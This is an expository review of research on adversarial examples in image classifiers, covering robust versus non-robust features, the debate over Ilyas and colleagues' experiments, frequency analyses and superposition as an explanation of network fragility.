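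If the two labels are "cat" and "dog", the attack gives a cat's weak cues exactly the same distribution as a dog's. In 900 of every 1,000 attacked cat pictures, the strong cue still points to "cat" while the weak cues point to "dog". About 100 of every 1,000 ordinary dog pictures have the same combination, because their strong cue is wrong. No classifier can distinguish these attacked cats from these dogs. A classifier that labels them all "cat" gets the 900 cats right and the 100 dogs wrong, which is nine correct answers for each mistake.

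In the other 100 attacked cat pictures, both kinds of cue point to "dog", as they do in 900 ordinary dog pictures. Answering "cat" for all of these would produce nine mistakes for each correct answer. A classifier can therefore get at most nine attacked pictures right for each mistake it makes on ordinary ones, so if it makes very few mistakes on ordinary pictures, it can't get many attacked ones right. More training data would not help, because the attacked cat pictures are identical to ordinary dog pictures with the same cues.

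The model may also explain why a perturbation designed for one network often works on another. Tsipras and colleagues note that classifiers trained on separate samples would all learn to use the same weak cues, so the same shift would fool them all.

Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s provided a comparison between the model and real images. A classifier trained in the ordinary way gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. One trained on perturbed images gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the maximum perturbation size. Some of the weak correlations may have been due to chance, just as 10,000 tosses of a fair coin typically produce about 50 heads more or fewer than 5,000. Separate experiments are needed to show whether photographs contain faint cues that also predict the labels of new images.

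*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that some of the altered images in this model are not proper adversarial examples. If a cat's strong cue is already wrong and the attacker reverses the weak cues, everything in the picture points to "dog", so "dog" is a reasonable answer. With 3,072 weak cues, "dog" is also a reasonable answer for most attacked cats whose strong cue is right, because the weak cues outweigh it. This is a good objection if the label depends only on what is in the picture. But editing a medical scan does not remove the tumour, so the patient would still receive the wrong diagnosis.

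Researchers also disagree about whether the conflict applies to real photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that it is "not intrinsic", because images of different categories in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on them. This is good evidence that such a classifier could exist for those images, but weaker evidence about new ones. The paper acknowledges that its results do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on every image that could arise. Images generated from Tsipras and colleagues' model would also be far apart, since any two differ by large random amounts in thousands of cues, yet the theorem still applies to them.

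A network may also end up fragile even when a robust alternative exists. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses how gradient descent, the usual training method, combines several useful features. In its mathematical setting, each unit in the network's hidden layer learns a weighted average of these features, which makes the network accurate on ordinary images but vulnerable to small perturbations. So even if a collection of photographs allows a network to be both accurate and robust, ordinary training may still produce one that is accurate but fragile.

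### When cues share their errors

The average of the weak cues reaches 99.7 percent only because their errors are independent. Pixels in photographs are correlated. If a cloud covers the sun, for example, the whole scene gets darker.

Even a slight dependence matters. Suppose that every pair of weak cues has a correlation, ρ, of 0.01, so that knowing one cue's error would explain only 0.01 percent of the variation in another's. The variance of the average is then

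(1 + (d − 1)ρ) / d ≈ 0.0103

compared with 0.0003 for independent cues. The standard deviation rises from 0.018 to about 0.10, and the accuracy falls from 99.7 percent to 69 percent. Adding more cues barely helps, because the shared part of the error never cancels. Even an unlimited number of them would leave the accuracy just above 69 percent, far below the 90 percent that the strong cue achieves.

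The damage is this severe because the label and the shared error both move all the cues in the same direction, so the classifier can't separate them. If the label instead raised half of the pixels and lowered the other half, like a fine texture, the classifier could subtract one half from the other, which would cancel the shared error and restore accuracy to 99.7 percent.

*Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives the general formula for the best weights when the noise follows a bell curve:

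w = Σ⁻¹ s

Here s is the expected difference between the two categories at each pixel, and Σ describes how the noise at each pair of pixels varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to patterns that are common in the noise and more to patterns that are rare in it. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be light or dark together, so faint cues are more likely to add up if they form fine texture than if they are broad changes in brightness.

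The texture classifier is just as fragile as the original average. Making the whole picture lighter would not affect it, but raising and lowering the right pixels by one grey level would again cut its accuracy to 0.3 percent.

### How close people and networks come to the limit

An ideal observer is the decision rule that uses all the information in a signal and so sets the upper limit of accuracy. If the weak cues are independent and are the only evidence, the ideal observer averages them. More generally, when the pattern is known exactly and the noise is the same at every pixel, the ideal observer multiplies each pixel value by the pattern's expected strength there and adds up the results.

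Researchers often measure performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the average responses to two kinds of image, in standard deviations of the response. A d′ of zero means guessing. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* defines efficiency as

efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)²

When pixels are independent and equally informative, the square of the ideal observer's d′ is proportional to the number of pixels. So a person with an efficiency of 25 percent does as well as an ideal observer that receives a quarter of the pixels. *Grouping in object recognition* explains that efficiency is also proportional to squared contrast, so this person needs twice the ideal observer's contrast to do equally well.

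People can come fairly close to the limit. *Contrast discrimination in noise* (Legge, Kersten and Burgess, 1987) reports that Burgess and colleagues measured an efficiency of 70 percent in 1981. Observers in that experiment had unlimited time to detect a slight increase in the contrast of a small patch of stripes in unchanging visual noise. Efficiencies were 30 percent or less in other experiments, which used flickering noise.

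These figures measure how well people collect information from the picture, after allowing for noise inside the eye and brain. Legge and colleagues separate the two limits with the formula

E = (N + Nₑ) / J

where E is the signal energy a person needs to detect the pattern, N is the noise in the picture, Nₑ is the equivalent amount of internal noise, and J is the efficiency. In a very noisy picture, internal noise hardly matters. In a clean one, it largely determines what a person can detect, and people fall far short of the ideal. A program that reads the image file has no such internal noise, so its advantage should be greatest for faint patterns in clean images.

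People are also less efficient at judging the fine features that distinguish some diseases. In *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues (2023) showed six people pairs of simulated lung scans and asked them to pick the malignant lesion, which was slightly larger than the benign one, had a blurrier edge or had a less uniform interior. After practice, each person made 2,000 choices under each of 24 conditions. Their average efficiency was 10 to 40 percent, although the lesions were easy to see. None of the six had medical training, so specialists might do better.

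Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, compared networks with the ideal observer. They simulated a camera that captured an average of about 300 photons per pixel, with the random variation that photon counts always have. For each pattern and contrast, they trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to say whether the pattern was present, using 300,000 noisy examples. They then measured its contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the contrast it needed to reach a d′ of 1.5. Squaring the ratio of its sensitivity to the ideal observer's gives an approximate efficiency:

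| Pattern | ResNet-18's sensitivity compared with the ideal observer's | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Regular stripes | 97% | 94% |
| Faces | 94% | 89% |
| Repeating textures | 82% | 67% |
| Irregular textures | about 33% | about 11% |
| Stripes with their pixels scrambled | about 30% | about 9% |

ResNet-18 needed a contrast of only about 0.12 percent to detect one of the repeating textures, even though photon noise typically changed each pixel by nearly 6 percent of its average value. The network must therefore have combined evidence from many pixels. It also matched the ideal observer when a small striped patch could appear in any of 16 places, a change that roughly halved the sensitivity of both.

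High efficiency does not protect a detector from attack. Adding the faint texture to a blank picture changes each pixel by less than one photon on average, but an efficient detector will still report it. The report would be correct, but users who took the texture as proof of something else, such as a disease, would be misled.

ResNet-18 also needed between 100,000 and 300,000 training examples to match the ideal observer at detecting stripes. Reith and Wandell trained it to detect one exactly repeated pattern at a time, whereas a disease looks different from patient to patient, so these results do not show that it would be equally efficient at diagnosis. Two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, were only about half as sensitive to faces as the ideal observer.

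ResNet-18 did badly on irregular textures and scrambled stripes because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits patterns that repeat or have smooth structure. Scrambling the pixels removes that structure but no information, so the ideal observer does equally well on scrambled and unscrambled stripes. Scrambling also did not affect a linear classifier with a separate weight for every pixel, which was much less sensitive than ResNet-18 to ordinary stripes but slightly more sensitive to scrambled ones. According to Reith and Wandell, skin rashes and bleeding in the retina can resemble the irregular textures, so a standard convolutional network could miss evidence of disease that a different design would detect.

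## Patterns that predict but that people cannot read

Tsipras and colleagues assumed that thousands of faint cues predict the label and worked out what would follow. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether real photographs contain such cues. They added small perturbations to photographs and trained networks on labels that matched only the perturbations and looked wrong to people. The networks then labeled ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. A perturbation can therefore carry information about what photographs show, but researchers disagree about what kind of information this is and how many adversarial examples depend on it.

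### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function that turns an image into a single number a feature. A score for how furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of all its pixel values. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and consider two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ above zero

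where E is the average over images. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature tends to agree with the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even when γ is zero. The cues in Tsipras and colleagues' model show the difference. If an attacker can shift every cue by up to 0.1, they score as follows:

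| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| The strong cue, right 90% of the time | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| One weak cue | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| The average of 3,072 weak cues | 0.94 | −0.94 |

The average of the weak cues is the most useful of the three features, but it is non-robust. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any feature that agrees with the label, so it does not favor the strong cue. Adversarial training measures the loss after the worst perturbation, and relying on the average increases that loss.

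The definitions of robust and non-robust features depend on the perturbation budget but not on human vision, so people may be able to see a non-robust feature or fail to make sense of a robust one.

The attacker's budget, meaning the limit on how much an image may be changed, is also a human choice, and it may fit the data badly. Suppose one pattern averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fainter pattern predicts the label correctly 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for the other, and the best classifier gives it 40 times as much weight. A change of 0.2 moves the fainter pattern from one label's average to the other's. That change is small in pixel values, but it equals four standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. For data that follow bell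 curves, Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability comes from this mismatch between how the attacker measures distance and how much the data naturally vary. Adversarial training reduces the mismatch by treating the faint patterns as if they varied more than they do, which lowers their weight.

### Learning from the wrong labels

The best-known experiment in the paper has five steps:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
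2. Choose a target label for every training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next label on CIFAR-10's list, so every cat gets "deer", every deer gets "dog" and every dog gets "frog".
3. Perturb each image so that the network returns the target label.
4. Replace the image's correct label with the target.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

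For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used the customary limit of 0.5 on the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's pixel values. The altered images look nearly identical to the originals, so the whole training set seems mislabelled to a person. The researchers also ran the experiment on part of ImageNet, which they had sorted into nine broad categories such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

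| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images with the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because its ten categories have the same number of images. In the ImageNet subset, 118 of the 203 original categories are kinds of dog, so accuracy there may depend mostly on the dog images.

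A person who learned from the next-label images would call cats "deer" and mislabel almost every test photograph. The new network gave the correct label 43.7 percent of the time and the next label only 16.2 percent of the time, so it had evidently learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered photographs. A perturbed cat still looks like a cat, but its non-robust features match those of a deer, and the network learns to connect those faint patterns with the label "deer". An ordinary photograph of a deer contains the same patterns, so the network labels it "deer", even though every visible deer in its training set was labeled "dog".

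A control experiment supports this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. The new network then learned what a person would learn, giving the next label 65.5 percent of the time and the correct label only 5.8 percent. A network that learns nothing from the perturbations should therefore score about 6 percent in the next-label version, not the 10 percent expected from guessing.

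The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten categories, so their accuracy did not depend only on quirks of the original test images. They were right 55 percent of the time after training with random targets and 44 percent after training with the next label. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on medical images.

The result supports Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples transfer between networks because separately trained networks learn the same faint patterns. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on next-label images made with a ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images.

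Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that someone could misuse the result to spoil a network by making small changes to every training image, while leaving all the labels correct. By his reasoning, changes limited to a size of 0.5 would be enough to make a network trained on CIFAR-10 give a chosen wrong label 43.7 percent of the time, for example by calling cats "bird" and dogs "deer".

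### Training without the fragile patterns

If ordinary networks are fragile because they learn non-robust features, then networks trained on images without those features should be more robust. Nobody can list the features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image using only the features that an adversarially trained network had extracted from it.

The researchers recorded an adversarially trained network's internal summary of a training image, taken from the layer just before its final answer. They then adjusted the pixels of a second, randomly chosen training image over 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same summary. They gave the rebuilt image the first image's label. Any pattern that the network ignores should still come from the randomly chosen image, so it should have no connection with the label.

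Finally, they trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without showing them any attacks. The budgets below again limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
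| Ordinary training on images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Training on images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5 to 48.2 percent. So changing only the training images can make a network much less fragile, although it gave far less protection than adversarial training.

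The images rebuilt with a standard network are just as informative. They mostly look like the randomly chosen photographs they started from, so their labels seem wrong to people. Yet a network trained on them classified 87.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. That is much higher than in the experiment with target labels, although here the researchers copied a whole internal summary into each image instead of only changing its predicted label.

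### Fine detail that looks blank

Networks also respond to hard-to-see patterns in ordinary photographs, without any designed perturbation. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split photographs into coarse and fine content using the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of striped patterns. Wide stripes, or low frequencies, carry the broad areas of light and colour, and narrow stripes, or high frequencies, carry the fine detail. In their main example, the low-frequency version of a CIFAR-10 photograph kept patterns with up to 12 light-dark cycles across the picture, and the high-frequency version kept the rest.

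Wang and colleagues present eight test photographs that a standard network labelled correctly. The low-frequency versions look almost the same as the originals to a person, but the network got all eight wrong. The high-frequency versions look nearly blank, and the network got all eight right. Because the researchers selected these photographs, the examples show that fine detail can decide a network's answer, but not that it often does.

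Fine detail was a poor guide when networks had nothing else to learn from. Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one kind of content and tested them on complete photographs:

| Cycles at which the content was divided | Trained on coarse content | Trained on fine content |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would give 10 percent. Fine content clearly succeeded only when the dividing line was at four cycles, and content above four cycles includes many edges that people can see. The test may understate the value of fine detail, because these networks were trained without the broad areas of light and colour that dominate complete photographs. Still, it doesn't show that invisible detail alone predicts the label well.

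Fine detail seems to matter more when combined with coarse content. A program that finds objects in larger photographs scored 35.6 on a standard measure with complete pictures, 27.5 with only the coarse content and 10.7 with only the fine content. In 1,684 of 5,000 photographs, however, the program recognised some objects better without the fine content, and people could see no reason for the improvement.

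Wang and colleagues also made a trained network less responsive to fine detail by blending neighbouring weights in its first layer. Its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 63.1 percent on ordinary images but rose from 0.3 to 8.6 percent under an attack of about 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 40.3 percent under the same attack. Sensitivity to fine detail therefore accounts for only some of the vulnerability, so "non-robust" and "high-frequency" are not the same thing.

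### Faint traces of visible features

The claim that adversarial examples come from real patterns in photographs depends on four premises:

- Perturbations carry patterns that predict the label of new photographs.
- Those patterns are fragile in themselves, and not just weak copies of visible features.
- They come from the photographs, and not just from the network that made the perturbations.
- Adversarial examples fool networks by changing these patterns.

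The online journal *Distill* published several challenges to these premises, along with replies. *A Discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces them.

Others have replicated the basic result, although its size varies. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) obtained 62.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4 percent with the next label as the target. Nakkiran obtained 33.2 percent with next-label targets in one version and 23.7 percent in another that limited each pixel's change to 8/255. All the next-label figures are well above the roughly 6 percent expected from a network that learns nothing from the perturbations.

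But the perturbations might work by adding weak traces of features that people can see. Nakkiran suggests that an attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. With random targets, the visible objects are unrelated to the labels, so even a slight blue tint could be worth learning. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy reached in the random-target experiment.

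This is a good objection to the random-target result but a weaker one against the next-label result. There, the network would have to favor a faint blue tint over an entire visible dog that consistently comes with the wrong label. In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues argue that such a network should mostly learn the visible dog, and theirs did not. But the evidence is less one-sided than they suggest, because in Nakkiran's version with the limit of 8/255, the network gave the next label 40.4 percent of the time and the correct one only 23.7 percent.

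The control experiment with an adversarially trained network provides better evidence. Its perturbations are designed to change robust features, so they should leak the most visible information. Networks trained on them scored 25.2 percent with random targets, close to Goh's estimate, but only 5.8 percent with the next label. Leakage can therefore explain part of the random-target result, but probably very little of the next-label result.

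### Mixtures of robust and fragile features

A feature can meet the definition of "useful and non-robust" without containing any fragile pattern that predicts the label. In another comment in *Distill*, Goh describes two ways to build such a feature. An "ensemble" combines many cues that are each nearly useless, as in the average of 3,072 weak cues. A "containment" mixes a useful robust feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing.

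For example, the strong cue in Tsipras and colleagues' model has a usefulness of 0.80. Adding the total of 3,072 pixels of pure noise, scaled to vary as much as the strong cue does, gives a combined feature with a usefulness of about 0.57. An attacker who can shift each pixel by 0.1 can move the noise total by more than five standard deviations, which lowers the usefulness to about −3.4. The combined feature meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but all its predictive value comes from the strong cue.

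Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that their experiments rule out mixtures as the explanation. If the perturbations had changed only the noise, the new networks would have learned to rely on noise and failed on ordinary photographs. The argument is convincing, so the experiments support a stronger claim than the definition expresses. It also makes Nakkiran's objection that the definition is vacuous less serious. He points out that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real images, so every collection of images has non-robust features under this definition.

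A harder objection to answer is that robust and non-robust features may not be separate at all. Crawford and colleagues cite 2021 work by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon as evidence that the two are entangled, and that networks can build robust features out of many useful non-robust ones. A combination of fragile patterns might be stable even though each pattern is not.

Entanglement would explain why networks trained on the rebuilt images resist stronger attacks so poorly. When Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment, such a network was right 42.2 percent of the time when attacks were limited to 3/255, but only 2.0 percent at 8/255. The adversarially trained network used to rebuild the images scored 83.2 and 61.6 percent. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found little protection under AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks,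 and concluded that robust features are not enough to make a network robust.

Crawford and colleagues give a different explanation. They took the network trained on the rebuilt images and used it to rebuild the images again. The new images looked like those made with a standard network, with little visible connection to their labels. This suggests that the network had returned to using fragile patterns, even though its training images came from a robust network. So a photograph can't be cleanly separated into robust and non-robust features, because whether a feature is robust also depends on how the network combines it with others. The second experiment partly assumed a clean separation, though the first does not require one.

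### Knowledge copied from another network

The perturbations come from a network trained on correctly labelled photographs, so they may simply transfer what that network learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, made this point without altering any images. He trained a new network only on photographs that another network had mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test images. He argues that Ilyas and colleagues' result is a special case of learning from another network's errors.

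Such errors can be informative. If a network classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, the photograph probably contains something that usually accompanies cats. A second network trained on many of these mislabelled images can learn what they have in common and use it to recognise real cats. In Ilyas and colleagues' random-target experiment, the labels alone contain no such information. It comes from the perturbation, which alters each image to make the first network classify it as its target.

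Ilyas and colleagues also got good results when the new network had a different design from the old one, so it cannot just be copying the old network's weights. It may well be copying the features that the old network used, but that is consistent with the researchers' claim. If those features had been accidents of the old network's training, a new network that relied on them would have done badly on photographs neither network had seen. Wallace's result makes the experiment less mysterious and shows that such features can also be passed on without perturbations, but it does not show that the features are useless.

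### Other ways of training

A pattern that predicts labels on new photographs might still be useful only to networks trained in a particular way. Li and colleagues tested this with three training methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar summaries to differently edited copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove added noise.

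They trained networks by each of these methods, and by ordinary training with labels, on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's summaries and tested it on ordinary photographs. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary training images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. A ratio of 0.307 means the classifier was right at most 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

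Similarly, adversarial examples made for one network trained with labels often fooled others trained with labels, even those with different designs, but rarely fooled networks trained by another method, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts tied to one training method than to real features. They compare these features to backdoors, which are meaningless marks that someone plants in training images to control a network's answers.

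This finding limits how widely useful the patterns are, but the comparison with backdoors is overstated. A backdoor predicts a label because someone planted it, whereas a network can use non-robust features to label photographs that nobody has altered. Li and colleagues also call a feature "useful" only if it works with every training method, which is a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues use.

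Faint patterns are especially likely to score poorly on this test. Images rebuilt with a standard network mostly look like unrelated photographs, and training without labels does little to make a network preserve a slight texture when it could represent the whole visible scene instead. The linear classifier cannot recover a texture that is missing from the network's summary. The poor scores therefore show that methods without labels often miss these patterns, not that the patterns fail to predict the label.

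*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the patterns are useful for prediction and suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't take in patterns spread over a whole picture.

### Perturbations that carry no usable pattern

Even if photographs contain real but fragile patterns, an attack may succeed without using them. Nakkiran designed perturbations to avoid these patterns. He trained eleven networks on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point, and attacked one of them. At every step, his method pushed that network towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten on the correct one. Altering a pattern that all the networks had learned would also have changed the other ten's answers, so the method had to find weaknesses specific to the network under attack.

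With each pixel changed by at most 8/255, these perturbations fooled the first network 98.6 percent of the time, almost as often as a standard attack. On a newly trained network, they produced the target label only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the next-label experiment with these perturbations. The network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations, giving the correct label for ordinary photographs 2.5 percent of the time and the next label 75.9 percent of the time.

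Nakkiran also created a task in which the images contain no fragile pattern to learn. Each picture is either all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels, which distorted the network's boundary between black and white.

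Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples use predictive patterns. Their main point was that fixing faults in networks will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as networks also use real but fragile patterns. They added that new networks learn nothing from perturbations that do not transfer, as their explanation of transfer would predict. Both points are fair, but the reply gives up the stronger reading their paper's title invites, that all adversarial examples use predictive patterns.

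Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks use each kind of weakness. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged the probabilities the copies gave each label. They then divided how far a perturbation moved this average by the typical distance between ordinary images with the two labels concerned. A score of 1 means that the copies' average output differs as much between the original and altered images as it does between, say, ordinary images of a cat and a deer. A score near 0 means that the perturbation affects little except the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call examples with scores near 0 "adversarial bugs".

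The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with scores below 0.10:

| Budget | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

The smallest perturbations that fool a standard network mostly exploit faults specific to that network, while those at the usual limit of 8/255 nearly always change something that the other networks use too. This counts against the idea that invisible perturbations work by changing real patterns, because the changes people are most likely to miss are also the least likely to involve a pattern that networks share.

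These shares apply to one method of attack, not to every perturbation that could succeed. Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at 8/255, where the standard attack found almost none. The score also depends on the assumption that anything several networks share comes from the photographs. Networks with the same design and training could also share a flaw, so transfer is weaker evidence of a real pattern than successful learning is. Crawford and colleagues therefore checked that networks learn little from perturbations chosen not to transfer. Networks trained on such perturbations with random targets were 11.3 percent accurate on ordinary images, barely better than guessing.

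Bugs are also less stable. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured altered images. Images from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time. Those designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9 percent of the time, and 85.7 percent went back to the correct label. The wrong answers occupied small, steep pockets, so a slight further change usually restored the right one. Such faults may also come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

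A training method that discourages these steep pockets reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 percent and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5 to 79.1 percent. But it did not make the patterns that networks share harder to alter. The average change needed stayed at about 3 steps out of 255, compared with about 13 for an adversarially trained network.

Some fragile patterns in photographs are therefore predictive, and a network that uses them will remain open to attack even if better training removes its individual faults. But a successful attack does not prove that the network was relying on such a pattern. The evidence would be stronger if other networks could learn from the perturbation and then recognise unaltered photographs.

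## Explanations that look inside the network

Some adversarial examples change faint patterns that real photographs contain, and others exploit faults in a single network. Either way, the network turns thousands of tiny pixel changes into one confident wrong answer. One explanation is that networks store more features than they have room for, so the features interfere with one another. Another is that the set of images a network confidently classifies as, for example, a cat is so large that every picture is close to it.

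### Packing features into too few dimensions

Each layer of a network converts an image into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers who study networks' inner workings often assume that each property a layer represents, such as "furry" or "striped", corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. They call these properties features, using the word more narrowly than Ilyas and colleagues do.

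A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition is useful because most pictures contain only a few of the features, so overlapping ones rarely occur together.

To detect feature j, the network measures how far the activations extend in that feature's direction, vⱼ:

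vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here h is the list of activations, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and the sum runs over every feature except j. The overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The sum is the interference, a signal for feature j that comes entirely from other features.

With 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap can't be less than about 0.2. Suppose the "furry" direction has an overlap of 0.2 or −0.2 with each of the other 99, and the network subtracts 0.2 from its reading to remove stray signals. If a picture contains no fur but has one other feature at a full strength of 1, the reading is at most 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. An attacker who shifts all 99 other features by just 0.05, each in whichever direction helps, produces a reading of

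99 × 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.2 ≈ 0.79

The network now detects fur at nearly four-fifths of full strength in a picture that has none. Shifts in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.1, which the subtraction would remove. This is the linear argument applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used very small networks that learned to compress a list of features and then rebuild it. An attacker could change each input by a total of at most a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. But the researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes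 to adversarial examples in practice.

### Evidence from toy models and image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units, and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature appeared, from every input down to one input in ten. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable to attack. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 with the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

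The one exception was that vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, probably because each feature then interfered with only one other.

Making features rarer also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make the networks look less vulnerable, because fewer outputs are active for an attacker to influence. Their reverse experiment addresses the concern better, because they kept the data the same and trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features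 seems to matter as well.

If superposition is the main cause, making a network more robust reduces the number of features it can represent. A toy network with 20 hidden units and no superposition can represent at most 20 of the 100 features.

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so nobody can count how many share a dimension. Gorton and Lewis therefore measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that more superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. When they allowed 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of a standard one.

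A many-step attack also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, ordinary photographs activated 126 entries on average, and photographs altered by the attack activated 351, as one would expect if the attack slightly changed many features at once. Photographs altered by a single-step attack, however, activated only 128.

Gorton and Lewis could not think of anything other than reduced superposition that would make the activations easier to rebuild. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard fine detail. Their activations would then be simpler and easier to rebuild with any method, whether or not the features overlapped.

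Other work also casts doubt on the measure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that estimated the number of features differently. In that study, adversarial training reduced the number on difficult tasks or in small networks, but increased it on simple tasks when the network had capacity to spare. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that autoencoders whose dictionaries had barely changed from a random starting point scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

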